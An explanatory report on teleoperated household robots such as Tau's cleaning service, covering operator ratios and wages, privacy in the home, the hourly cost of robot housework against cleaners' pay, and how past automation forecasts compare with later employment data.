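To fold a shirt or make a bed, the operator makes the motions while sensors track them, and the robot copies each movement. Software on the robot keeps it upright, because the operator can't directly feel the robot's balance and couldn't react quickly enough to prevent a fall.

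For easier tasks, the operator can let the robot work alone and take over if it gets stuck. Accounts differ on how much it can do alone. Koch said in August that people mostly decided where it should vacuum. In November his co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said it could vacuum and mop without help. The robot may have improved by then, or it may vacuum by itself once the operator has chosen an area. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the published accounts don't establish how much of a job the robot completes alone or how often someone intervenes.

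The operator also has to keep the robot away from people. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, told CBS News that a fallen humanoid may thrash about as it tries to get up, and could hit someone nearby. Tau's operators can make a robot lie down, which effectively switches it off.

Tau gets training data as well as a fee from each visit. It records the video, the distance measurements and every movement command the operator sends, including those used to rescue robots that got stuck while working alone. Imitation training needs these recordings. Pebblebed, one of Tau's investors, explains on its page *Tau Robotics* why the company wants them: "There is no web full of robots doing housework."

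### Why delay matters

An operator always sees the home slightly late. The camera has to capture and compress an image, the network has to carry it, and the operator's command then has to travel back. In that time the robot's hand moves a distance of

d = v·t

where v is its speed and t the total delay. At 30 centimetres a second and a delay of a tenth of a second, the hand travels three centimetres before any correction can reach it, even if the operator reacts instantly. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it travels nine. To keep the error under one centimetre at that delay, the operator would have to slow the hand to about three centimetres a second. Delay is one reason why remote-controlled housework is slow, along with clumsy grippers and the lack of touch.

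Distance adds to the delay. Light takes at least 0.11 seconds to travel through optical fibre from San Francisco to Manila and back, and real connections take longer. That is tolerable for sending a robot to the next room but awkward for picking up a wine glass, so an operator in the same city has an advantage as long as the robot needs someone to guide its hands. If robots learned to make delicate movements themselves and needed only occasional decisions from a person, the remaining work could more easily be sent abroad.

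### Robots per operator

How much labour teleoperation saves depends on how many robots one remote worker can look after at once. If each robot needs help for a share q of the time, one person can look after at most 1/q robots. Robots that need help 5% of the time would therefore allow at most 20 robots per operator.

In practice the number has to be lower, because robots sometimes need help at the same time. If ten robots each need help 5% of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once 9% of the time. With 20 robots, this rises to 26%. Waiting may not matter for a robot holding a sock, but it does for one that has left a tap running.

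Few companies publish a ratio. The table includes two services outside the home because household examples are so scarce.

| Service | What the remote worker does | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tau's home cleaning | Steers or supervises a robot for the whole visit | 1 |
| NEO with a 1X Expert | Steers the robot through an unfamiliar chore | 1 |
| Kiwibot's food delivery, 2019 | Sends directions every few seconds | Up to 3 |
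| Telexistence's shelf-stocking in Japanese shops | Watches for failures and takes over | About 50 |

The figure for Telexistence, a Japanese robot maker, comes from a 2025 investigation by the news site Rest of World, which reported that operators had to take over about 4% of the time. The two figures can't both be right if the 4% is a share of working hours, since 50 robots would then need two operators at any moment. More likely, the 4% is a share of tasks, or the robots spend much of the day waiting for shelves to empty. Stocking drinks in a shop fridge is far more uniform than tidying a home.

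A one-hour visit from two Tau robots currently takes two hours of operators' time, plus the time someone spends transporting the robots. That is more labour than an hour with a human cleaner, who would probably also get more done. If Tau reached ten robots per operator, the visit would take 12 minutes of an operator's time.

### Who the operators are

Tau's operators are background-checked employees who work at its San Francisco premises, according to PYMNTS. Tau has not published their pay, but the city's minimum wage is more than $19 an hour, which is above the national median for maids on company payrolls. Operators also don't have to lift furniture or breathe cleaning fumes. Weinzierl argues that few people want to be cleaners because the work causes injuries and has high staff turnover.

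Telexistence's robots in Japan have operators in Manila. Rest of World found about 60 of them working for a contractor, Astro Robotics, which watched the robots round the clock. Employees said they earned between $250 and $315 a month, or roughly $1.45 to $1.80 an hour for a 40-hour week. Operators wear a headset to take over a robot, and some suffered dizziness and nausea. Kiwibot, the delivery company that later became Robot.com, had used a similar arrangement in California. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that its operators lived in Colombia and earned less than $2 an hour.

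No comparable investigation covers home-robot operators in poor countries, and Tau shows that a company can start with local staff. But the shop and delivery robots show that employers will hire operators abroad when the robots need only occasional help. A woman who leaves the Philippines to work as a maid in Singapore may not see her children for years, while an operator in Manila can go home after her shift but earns a Manila wage.

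### People paid to record chores

Other workers film themselves doing chores so that companies can train robots on the footage, but never control a robot. The basic equipment is a head strap and a smartphone, according to Hisparob's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Ali Ansari, chief executive of the data company Micro1, estimates that robotics companies now spend more than $100 million a year on such real-world data.

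The data company Objectways hires people in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, to record tasks for clients. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2025 that one employee folded hand towels hundreds of times in front of a camera, and that small errors in the sequence could make a recording unusable. Clients also ask for videos of people making coffee and sandwiches, according to *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026). Ravi Shankar, who runs the company, acknowledged that robots are meant to take over some jobs and said this would free people for "better things".

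Pay varies widely. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2026 that Micro1 paid a medical student in Nigeria $15 an hour to film chores in a studio apartment. That is more than many domestic workers in the United States earn for doing chores, but it is contract work and demand may not last. Tesla offered $25.25 to $48 an hour in 2024 for people to wear a motion-capture suit and headset and walk for more than seven hours a day.

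In New York, Micro AGI sends people to clean homes for free through its Shift app, provided they can record everything. The two who came to a reporter's apartment in the BBC's *Why an AI company cleaned my New York City apartment for free* were college graduates in their mid-twenties who had worked at start-ups and were looking for work. The cleaners do an ordinary cleaning job while producing training data for their possible replacement.

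### Cameras in the home

Human cleaners also see unmade beds and unpaid bills, but they don't normally film them. Tau's customers can't refuse the recording. The company keeps footage indefinitely unless a customer asks Tau to delete it, and it trains on video with unblurred faces. Engineers and outside contractors that store or process data have access to the footage, and supervisors and support staff can see it if a problem arises. Customers grant Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, which continues after they close their accounts, according to The Gadgeteer (2026).

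Tau says it won't use deleted footage again but can't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The company promises not to sell customers' personal information or run facial recognition. Guests and children may appear in the footage, but only the customer accepts the terms.

Other companies say they take steps to protect privacy. Shift says it blurs faces, names, documents and screens before using its recordings, according to *Startup offers free home cleaning*. 1X has said its operators need the owner's approval to take control of NEO, and that owners can block off parts of the home and have people blurred. Blurring makes it harder to identify someone, but a robot still needs a clear view of most objects to clean around them.

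The privacy risk extends to contractors who handle the robot's images. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* investigated images from test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent the images to a data-labelling company, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted some of them in online groups. The testers had agreed to be recorded but probably didn't expect strangers to share the pictures.

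The Chinese company Unitree makes the bodies of Tau's robots. In the week Tau launched, American regulators banned new imports of Chinese-made humanoids because of unpatched security flaws. Tau can keep using the robots it has, but the ban may make it hard to buy more. Koch says Tau built its own cameras, networking and computers and has full control over the data.

### What remote control changes about dependence

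Tau's customers still depend on workers in the plainest sense, because they need someone to do the cleaning. The worker is now in an office instead of the customer's kitchen, which makes her easier to overlook, and the current service takes more of her time than a conventional cleaning would. Remote control can make cleaning safer or more pleasant for her without making the household less dependent on her labour.

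Whether the household needs cheap labour depends on how many robots each operator runs. If each runs one, wages per robot-hour are at least $19 in San Francisco and less than $2 at Manila pay, which gives a company a strong reason to look for poorer workers. If each runs 50, the figures fall to 38 cents and 4 cents, and a customer could easily afford the San Francisco wage. A company might still move the work abroad to save the difference, but its customers would no longer depend on anyone being poor.

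The companies reply that operators are temporary. Koch expects to phase them out around 2028 or 2029. Goldberg thinks robots will need another decade to clean homes effectively, and other experts told CBS News at least five or ten years. Koch has seen more of Tau's robots than they have, but he also has to raise money and find customers. An early sign of progress towards phasing out operators would be a published ratio above one robot per operator in ordinary homes. Even then, the last operators may stay for a long time, because rare problems are the hardest to automate.

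Koch also says that many of Tau's first customers had no cleaner before or rarely used one, so the service "mainly just makes the market bigger". If so, Tau has displaced few cleaners so far. Tau has published no survey to support Koch's claim, and people who join a waiting list for a robot may not resemble later customers. The claim also doesn't refute the view that the rich need other people's labour, because a household that used to mop its own floors and now books Tau has begun to rely on two people.

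## What an hour of robot housework costs

Cleaners charge by the hour, while a household that buys a robot pays most of the cost at once. A fair comparison also has to allow for slow work and for the pay of any remote operator. This formula gives the cost of as much housework as a person does in an hour:

c = [(P/L + M)/H + w/k]/s

Here P is the robot's price, L its lifespan in years, M its yearly upkeep and H the hours it works a year. The operator earns w an hour and looks after k robots at once, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

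### A $20,000 robot

Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts three years, needs $1,000 of upkeep a year and works 1,000 hours a year, a little under three hours a day. The machine alone costs $7.67 an hour. An operator who earns $20 an hour and steers only this robot brings that to $27.67. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it takes two hours to do an hour of human work, which costs about $55. If each operator looks after ten robots, the same work costs about $19, and with no operator, about $15.

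The price is that of 1X's humanoid NEO. Humanoid prices vary widely, from $13,500 for a small Unitree model to $130,000 for Figure's latest in Epoch AI's listing. The three-year lifespan is a guess, but NEO's specifications make it reasonable. 1X's *NEO* rates the drives that move the joints at two million cycles under normal load. A joint that moved once every five seconds would reach that after about 2,800 hours. Electricity adds only about four cents an hour at American prices, because a full charge of 842 watt-hours lasts four hours.

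Half human speed is an optimistic assumption. Epoch AI estimates that household robots are two to ten times slower than people, and finds that robots from Figure and Physical Intelligence take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | One operator per robot | Ten robots per operator | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55 | $19 | $15 |
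| Price falls to $10,000 | $49 | $13 | $9 |
| Robot works as fast as a person | $28 | $10 | $8 |
| Robot works at a fifth of a person's speed | $138 | $48 | $38 |
| Operator earns $2 an hour | $19 | $16 | $15 |
| Household uses the robot 200 hours a year | $117 | $81 | $77 |

When each robot has its own operator, the operator's pay makes up 72% of the $55 hourly cost. Halving the robot's price saves only $7 an hour, but making robots independent enough for one operator to run ten saves $36. Hiring an operator in Manila at $2 an hour would save just as much, if the connection delay allowed it.

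Once operators are rare, the cost depends mostly on how many hours the robot works. A household that now has a cleaner for two hours a week would need a half-speed robot for about 200 hours a year, leaving it idle for the other 8,560. Each hour's worth of cleaning would cost $77 even without an operator. The cost would be lower if light use made the robot wear out more slowly, but batteries and software age even when the robot is idle.

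In the rows on speed, the robot's hours stay constant, so a slower robot gets less done. But most homes have a roughly fixed amount of housework. A family with 500 hours of chores a year could let a robot five times slower than a person work seven hours a day. The machine would still cost $15 per hour's worth of work, because neither its yearly cost nor the amount of work has changed. If each robot had its own operator, though, the operator's share would rise from $40 to $100. Slowness therefore raises the cost mainly for robots with their own operators.

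### What cleaners cost

American maids on company payrolls earn a median of $17.07 an hour. The lowest-paid tenth earn $13.29 or less and the highest-paid tenth $23.35 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 37-2012.00*. A household that books through a company pays more than the wage, because the price also covers travel, insurance, unfilled hours and profit.

In Britain, the minimum wage for adults has been £12.71 an hour, or about $17, since April 2026, and self-employed cleaners usually charge more. Belgian households pay less than the full cost of cleaning because the government subsidizes it. In 2025, a voucher for an hour of cleaning cost a household in Flanders €10, or about $12.

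India has no standard rate, and private arrangements vary widely. One woman in Bengaluru pays 7,000 to 8,000 rupees a month for a cook who makes meals for two, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). If the cook comes for an hour a day, 26 days a month, she pays roughly $3 an hour. This is only one household, and someone who sweeps and mops would probably earn less.

The table gives the highest price at which a robot without an operator would match each rate, assuming the robot lasts three years and yearly upkeep is 5% of the price.

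| Who does the work now | Cost per hour | Matching robot price, 500 hours of work a year | Matching robot price, 100 hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cleaning company, if it charges twice the median wage | $34 | $44,300 | $8,900 |
| American maid at the median wage, or British cleaner at the legal minimum | $17 | $22,200 | $4,400 |
| Flemish cleaner paid partly by voucher | $12 | $15,700 | $3,100 |
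| Cook in Bengaluru | $3 | $3,900 | $800 |

A $20,000 robot that could do housework unaided would therefore already be competitive in an American or British home with ten hours of housework a week, but no robot on sale can do this. If each robot needs its own operator at $20 an hour, the operator alone costs $40 per hour's worth of work. That is more than any rate in the table, so the robot would be uncompetitive even if it were free.

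The comparison also assumes that the robot does everything properly. If a cleaner on $17 an hour had to redo a tenth of its work, the cost would rise from $15 to about $17, eliminating the robot's advantage even without the cost of any broken dishes.

### NEO's rent and Tau's hourly price

1X rents out NEO for $499 a month, or $5,988 a year. That is close to the $6,000 a year the formula gives for a $20,000 robot that lasts four years and needs $1,000 of upkeep a year. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, a customer who used it for 1,000 hours a year would pay about $12 for the work a person does in an hour, and one who used it for 200 hours would pay about $60.

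The rent leaves almost no money to pay the experts who steer NEO. If 1X pays them $20 an hour, a customer who books one for an hour every day would cost the company about $600 a month, more than the rent. The offer makes sense if most customers book few sessions, if the robots soon need less help, or if 1X is willing to lose money to get started.

Weave's newer home robot, Isaac 1, is meant to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. It costs $7,999 to buy or $449 a month to rent, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). The rent adds up to the purchase price in about 18 months, compared with 40 months for a NEO. The two companies evidently set their rents to cover different things, so neither rent is a reliable guide to what a robot costs to run.

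Tau's cleaning service began at $30 for an hour with one robot. It now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots and $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America. If these visits last an hour, regular customers still pay $30 per robot-hour. At that rate, a robot working at half a person's speed would cost $60 for the work a person does in an hour. geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby's robot took about three hours to do a $150 cleaning, or about $50 per robot-hour.

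Tau probably loses money on each visit. Its robots cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News. A robot that lasts three years, needs 5% upkeep and works 1,000 hours a year costs about $19 an hour, and paying an operator $20 an hour raises that to $39. Tau would have to use each robot for 2,000 hours a year to bring the total just below $30, excluding the minivan and the office. The company also gets training data from each visit, which may be worth more to it than the fee. The formula also leaves out the customer's time, since an adult has to stay at home throughout the visit.

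Services that send human workers can also charge less than their costs. In India, Snabbit and Urban Company's InstaHelp, two apps that send people to clean or wash dishes at short notice, together take more than 100,000 orders a day. Snabbit loses up to 250 rupees on an order (Ghosh 2026, *Snabbit Crosses 100,000 Daily Bookings, But Losing Upto Rs 250 Per Order*), and 250 rupees is most of what the Bengaluru cook earns in an hour. If a robot company charged less than such an app, the lower price might only reflect larger losses for its investors.

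### The same sum for a robot vacuum

A good robot vacuum costs about $1,000. If it lasts five years, needs $100 a year for bags, brushes and mop pads, and runs for 300 hours a year, it costs $1 an hour. If it works at half the speed of a person with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, it costs $2 to do what that person does in an hour.

A robot vacuum has no remote operator, but its owner does some of the same work. If the owner spends ten minutes a week picking up cables and emptying tanks, that is nearly nine hours a year. In the formula, the owner counts as an operator who could look after about 35 vacuums. Valuing the owner's time at $20 an hour raises the cost to about $3 per hour of vacuuming, far below an American cleaner's wage.

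This makes the vacuum look better than it is, because it cleans more often than most people would. A half-speed robot that runs for 300 hours a year does 150 hours' worth of vacuuming. If the household used to spend half an hour a week on vacuuming, the robot replaces only 26 hours of work a year. It then costs $18 for each hour it replaces, slightly more than the median maid's wage. A basic $300 model with $50 of yearly upkeep would cost $11 an hour. Owners would not have paid a cleaner for the other 124 hours, though they may well enjoy the cleaner floors.

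The same caution applies to general household robots. A family that owned one might have it tidy the living room three times a day, which would lower the cost per hour without saving anyone more work.

### Why cheap labour slows the adoption of machines

Krenz and Strulik's model implies that households should replace servants with machines later where servants earn less. The best evidence that employers behave this way comes from factories.

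*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, links American census data to records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021. States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the paper compares similar manufacturers on opposite sides of a state border. A 10% higher minimum wage made a firm about 8% more likely to adopt robots, relative to the average rate. If 100 firms in 10,000 would otherwise have bought a robot, about 108 would with the higher minimum wage.

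Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the sample covered about 240,000 single-site firms. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland, so they would have missed a firm that bought them from an American dealer. They did not measure what happened to the workers. Lichtenberg also describes similar findings from Turkey and Germany. In Turkey, medium-sized and large firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5% in 2016. In Germany, plants with many manual workers in simple, routine jobs were the most likely to respond to the introduction of a national minimum wage in 2015 by adopting robots.

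In *People Versus Machines* (2017), Lordan and Neumark studied American workers instead of machines. After minimum wages rose, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of the jobs that machines could do. This is weaker evidence about whether employers adopt machines, since they can also respond to higher wages by hiring more experienced people.

Wages influence which machines engineers invent as well as which ones firms buy. According to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used firms' patents to estimate that a 1% rise in low-skilled wages leads to 2% to 5% more automation patents. They also studied Germany's Hartz labour reforms of the early 2000s, which were meant to get unemployed people into work and tended to hold down low wages. After the reforms, foreign firms that did more of their business in Germany produced relatively fewer automation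 inventions. Nain and Wang (2023) cite economic historians who argue that scarce, expensive labour also led to faster technological progress in eighteenth-century Britain and the nineteenth-century United States.

When migration policy directly changes the supply of workers, researchers can test the effects. Until 1964, the bracero programme let American farms hire Mexican workers for the season. The government ended it partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. In a study published in 2018, Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found no such rise in the states that had relied most on braceros. Farmers there turned to machines where they could, including an existing tomato harvester, and grew less of some crops that had to be picked by hand.

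None of these studies covers private homes, where wages probably have less effect on automation for now. A factory robot may work thousands of hours a year and cost close enough to what a worker does that a small rise in pay makes it worth buying. In Bengaluru, even an operator-free robot with 500 hours of work a year would cost five times as much as the cook, so her employer would have no financial reason to replace her even if her pay doubled. The tomato growers could also replace bracero workers only because a harvester was available. If the government had ended the programme twenty years earlier, they would have had no machine to use. Households that lose their cleaner today are in much the same position, except for floors and dishes.

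Where wages are low, companies also have more to gain from organising workers than from replacing them. *India's domestic workers go online as instant services boom* (Srivastava and Kumar, 2026) reports that Indian start-ups are trying to organise an unregulated trade in domestic work. An app that fills the idle gaps in a cleaner's day makes her cheaper to hire, so a robot has to cost less to compete.

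### Which households would buy first

The first buyers are likely to be rich people who have large homes and a lot of housework, and who live where help is expensive. NEO's rent is about 7% of the median American household income (roughly $84,000 in 2024) and 2.4% of a $250,000 income. In Bengaluru, the same rent would pay for more than five cooks.

Households that already employ someone for many hours have the most to save, but they may have the least reason to switch while the person does the work better. Couples who work long hours and do their own chores are also likely buyers. They would compare the robot's cost with the value of their own time, so someone who values an evening hour at $50 might accept a robot that costs twice as much as a cleaner. Older people living alone may want a robot badly but have too little housework to bring down its hourly cost.

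Poorer households would generally get robots later. In *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?*, Hertog and Hollis (2022) point out that poorer men and women already spend more time on housework than richer ones. They argue that automation could widen this gap in free time because cleaning robots cost a lot. They contrast this with a 1957 novel by Robert Heinlein, whose inventor wants to sell couples a machine that does everything in the home for about the price of a good car. NEO already costs less than half as much as the average new car in the United States, but it is still far from doing everything in the home.

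Households with little housework could lower their costs by sharing a robot. If ten households each needed a robot for 200 hours a year, one robot could serve them all, and the machine's share of the hourly cost would fall from $77 to under $8. Someone would have to move it between homes, though, and a robot that worked 2,000 hours a year might not last three years. Sharing would be easier in an apartment building with a lift than on a street of houses. Hotels and offices could keep a robot busy without sharing it, and Epoch AI expects the same abilities to be valuable there.

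Epoch AI also thinks a robot that folded laundry and cleaned autonomously, with a success rate above 90%, would have a large consumer market even at about $20,000. By the formula, it would be worth that price to a family with ten hours of chores a week. A household that needs two hours a week would do better to hire a cleaner at the median wage until the robot's price fell to about $4,400, or a cleaning company until it fell to about $8,900. Isaac 1 already costs less than that, but making beds and tidying rooms is only part of a cleaner's job.

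Below $4,400, robots would make financial sense for many American households that have never hired anyone. For a family like the one in Bengaluru, the price would have to fall to about $800 if the robot replaced only two hours of help a week. Cleaners could delay this by charging less, and governments could delay it by subsidising cleaners, as Belgium's does. Cheaper robots also wouldn't reduce the operator's pay. If every robot still needed its own operator at $20 an hour, cutting the robot's price from $20,000 to $2,000 would only reduce the cost of an hour's worth of work from $55 to about $42.

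## Forecasts of job losses and the employment record

Forecasts of how many cleaners and cooks machines will replace usually start from experts' opinions on what machines could do, and seldom from what an hour of robot housework costs. Experts rate jobs or tasks, and forecasters combine the ratings into a figure for each occupation or for the whole economy. Newspapers tend to report that figure as the share of jobs that will disappear.

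Two things have to happen before a task that a machine could do becomes a lost job. Employers have to buy the machine, and then they have to cut paid hours instead of giving staff other work. The share of paid hours lost is roughly

a·u·r

where a is the share of working time that machines could take over, u is the share of employers that use them, and r is the share of the freed time that those employers stop paying for. If machines could do 46% of cleaning, a fifth of employers used them and half of the freed time came off the payroll, cleaners would lose 4.6% of their hours. Cheaper cleaning might also lead customers to order more of it, which would reduce the loss further.

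### A probability for every occupation

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) made the best-known forecast, that about 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Machine-learning researchers read job descriptions and labelled 37 occupations as fully automatable and 33 as not automatable. An algorithm then learned which job traits went with which label and used them to calculate a probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations in the data.

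Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 96% for restaurant cooks, 87% for food preparation workers, 81% for fast-food cooks and 77% for dishwashers. Maids, at 69%, and janitors, at 66%, fell just below their 70% threshold for high risk. The figure for cooks in private households was only 30%.

The 69% probability for maids is the algorithm's estimate of the chance that the job belonged with those the researchers had called automatable. It isn't the share of maids who will lose their jobs, or the share of a maid's work that machines can do. The method therefore doesn't support multiplying 69% by the 860,670 maids on American payrolls to predict 594,000 lost jobs.

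The figure for maids also conflicts with Frey and Osborne's own *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, where they expected automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports "long before the home or office". An LSE blog post about the risks to different occupations likewise described house cleaners as unlikely to be automated in the near future, because they handle so many different objects.

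The traits that the algorithm used probably explain the conflict. They included finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and came from the O*NET database, which rates how much of each trait a job demands from a person. Making a bed takes little dexterity by human standards, so the algorithm treated the job as fairly easy to automate. But no machine in regular use can do it, which is an example of Moravec's paradox. The algorithm's results also contradicted some of the labels it was given. The researchers had labelled waiters not automatable, but the algorithm gave them a 94% chance of automation, as the American Action Forum points out.

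Tasks vary a good deal within an occupation, so later researchers rated the tasks that individual workers reported doing. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used this approach for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

### Sixty-five experts on housework

Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked about unpaid chores instead of paid jobs. They invited 285 AI experts in Britain and Japan, and 65 took part between September 2020 and June 2021. The experts estimated how much of the time people spend on each of 17 tasks could be automated within five and ten years. After seeing a summary of everyone's answers and written arguments for the highest and lowest, all but eight changed their own estimates.

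The average over all tasks was 27% within five years and 39% within ten. The table shows some of the individual tasks.

| Task | Automatable within 5 years | Automatable within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dishwashing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
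| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

Every task has equal weight in the 39% figure, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of a family's total housework that machines could do.

The experts' average forecasts for automation within ten years ranged from 9% for the most pessimistic to 72% for the most optimistic. British experts expected 42% and Japanese experts 36%. In Britain men were more optimistic than women (46% against 38%), while in Japan they were slightly less so (35% against 38%). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men do so little housework that they see little demand for machines to do it. Experts in corporate research and start-ups, who were the closest to building such machines, expected 35%, compared with 40% among academics and 42% among people in business.

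Many experts also ignored the instruction to consider only what was technically possible. They rated childcare low mainly because they thought parents would never accept a machine, so their estimate of a partly reflects u.

The five-year forecasts ran out between September 2025 and June 2026, so they can be checked. The estimate for grocery shopping looks reasonable, since ordering online already saves many families the trip. The one for cleaning is defensible if floors make up about a third of the work. The experts also thought machines could take over almost a third of ironing and folding, but by late 2026 there were few home folding robots, and staff still helped them remotely. The forecasts were about right for software and robot vacuums but too high for work that needs hands.

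### What happened to jobs and pay

Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne's forecast, machines have not replaced many cooks or cleaners. American employers employed roughly 1.1 million restaurant cooks in 2014 and 1.4 million in 2023, even though Frey and Osborne had given this job one of the highest probabilities of automation.

The number of maids on company payrolls fell from about 925,000 in 2019 to 860,670 in 2025. The drop came in 2020, when hotels emptied, and many hotels have since stopped cleaning every room every day. The number has been recovering, and rose by 0.7% between 2024 and 2025.

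The table lists Frey and Osborne's probabilities beside recent pay. The 2024 pay figures come from sites that republish official statistics: workxyz's *Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* for maids, workxyz's *Janitors and Cleaners, Except Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* for janitors, and Singulariki's *Job outlook* for the other two groups. These sites give yearly pay, converted here to hourly pay at 2,080 hours a year.

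| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 forecast | Median hourly pay, 2024 | Median hourly pay, 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | $17.71 | $17.98 | 1.5% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 92% | $14.65 | $15.00 | 2.4% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% | $16.66 | $17.07 | 2.5% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 66% | $17.27 | $17.71 | 2.5% |

Consumer prices rose by about 2.4% over the same year, so only the cooks' pay clearly fell after inflation. In 2013 the median pay for maids was about $9.50 an hour, or 56% of the median for all American jobs. By 2025 it had risen by about 30% after inflation, to 70% of the median for all jobs. Higher state minimum wages and a shortage of workers after the pandemic probably account for most of this increase.

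Steady employment doesn't prove that machines had no effect, because the number of cooks might have grown faster without machines. But the most successful kitchen robots are in a few dozen restaurants, far too few to show up in national figures. Robotic floor scrubbers are more common, and a small effect on janitors' hours could easily go unnoticed.

### What official projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts that total American employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. The largest forecast loss is in office and administrative support, at 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%. Wagedex, a site that republishes the bureau's figures, calculates that food preparation and serving jobs will grow by 4.4%, slightly faster than total employment. It gives the number of private household cooks as 35,400 in 2025, with growth of 5.1%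 by 2035.

The previous round of projections, for 2024 to 2034, shows employment growing by 3.1% on average, but by only 0.4% for maids and 2.0% for janitors. Projected growth for cooks in institutions and cafeterias is also 2.0%, according to Wagedex's *Cooks, Institution and Cafeteria*.

These projections can't reveal a wave of automation because the bureau extends past relationships into the future, assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and sets employment in the final year close to the number of people who want to work. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. Its projection of 0.4% growth for maids therefore estimates what would happen if household robots progressed no faster than earlier machines did.

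Shocks such as the pandemic can also upset the projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Maids and housekeeping cleaners, projected employment levels in target year* gives a pre-pandemic projection of 1,470,700 maids for 2029, including the self-employed. In a scenario where the pandemic had a strong and lasting impact, the bureau lowered this by only 26,000. Its next projection, for 2030, was 1,350,300, about 120,000 below the original figure for 2029.

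If robots began to replace maids, few maids would need to be laid off. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* shows that the bureau expects 193,500 openings for maids each year, almost all of them because people leave the occupation. If robots removed a fifth of the 1.39 million jobs that households reported in 2025, spread evenly over ten years, about 28,000 jobs would be lost each year, equal to one opening in seven. Employers could make these cuts by not replacing everyone who left, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from a slow job market.

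### Nursing homes that bought robots

Restaurants and cleaning companies have published little about how their staffing changed after they bought robots. Japanese nursing homes provide better data, because a national survey asks them about both staffing and robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 homes surveyed in 2017, 26% of which had at least one robot. The most common type monitored residents and alerted staff when someone got out of bed or fell. Others helped staff lift people, or helped residents walk, wash and use the toilet.

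Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without them. But a well-run home might buy robots and also attract staff, so this comparison doesn't show that the robots caused the difference. Eggleston and colleagues therefore looked at government subsidies, which typically covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots than others, apparently for administrative reasons rather than because they were shorter of staff. If homes in those prefectures bought more robots and employed more people, the robots are a plausible cause.

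By this method, robots increased total staff by about 26%, care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. Robots also made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the extra employees were on temporary, part-time or other flexible contracts. The number of care workers on these contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home.

An increase of 26% would mean about 20 more people at an average home with 80 staff. That is a surprisingly large effect for a few bed sensors and lifting aids, especially since the homes' revenue did not rise noticeably. Part of the increase may be due to the survey counting people rather than hours. If a home replaced a full-time carer with two part-timers, its headcount would rise even if it paid for no more hours of care. The estimates for permanent staff were negative, though not statistically significant.

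A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), followed the same homes over time and also found that employment and retention rose when homes adopted robots. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact, and homes used restraints less and had fewer pressure sores among residents. Both studies found that robots did not reduce the number of carers, which is better established than the size of any increase.

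This is only limited evidence that cleaners would keep their jobs. Japan had a severe shortage of carers, who earned barely more than the minimum wage, so a care home that saved some of their time had good reason to keep them. The robots also took over watching and lifting residents but left most of the work to people. A family that bought a robot able to clean the whole flat would have much less reason to keep its cleaner.

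### Offices before kitchens

Frey and Osborne expected creativity, social intelligence and skilled handling of objects to hold back automation. Handling objects has proved as hard to automate as they expected. But software now writes, draws and programs well enough to affect the jobs of writers, illustrators and programmers, so the first clear signs of job losses from AI are in offices.

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and a partner organisation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies not hiring people.

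The figure of 1.5 million depends on the trend and the jobs chosen. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, got about twice as many in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the growth of 2015 to 2019 for a different group of industries. Both methods attribute whatever happened after a break in the trend to the break itself, and the institute concedes that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

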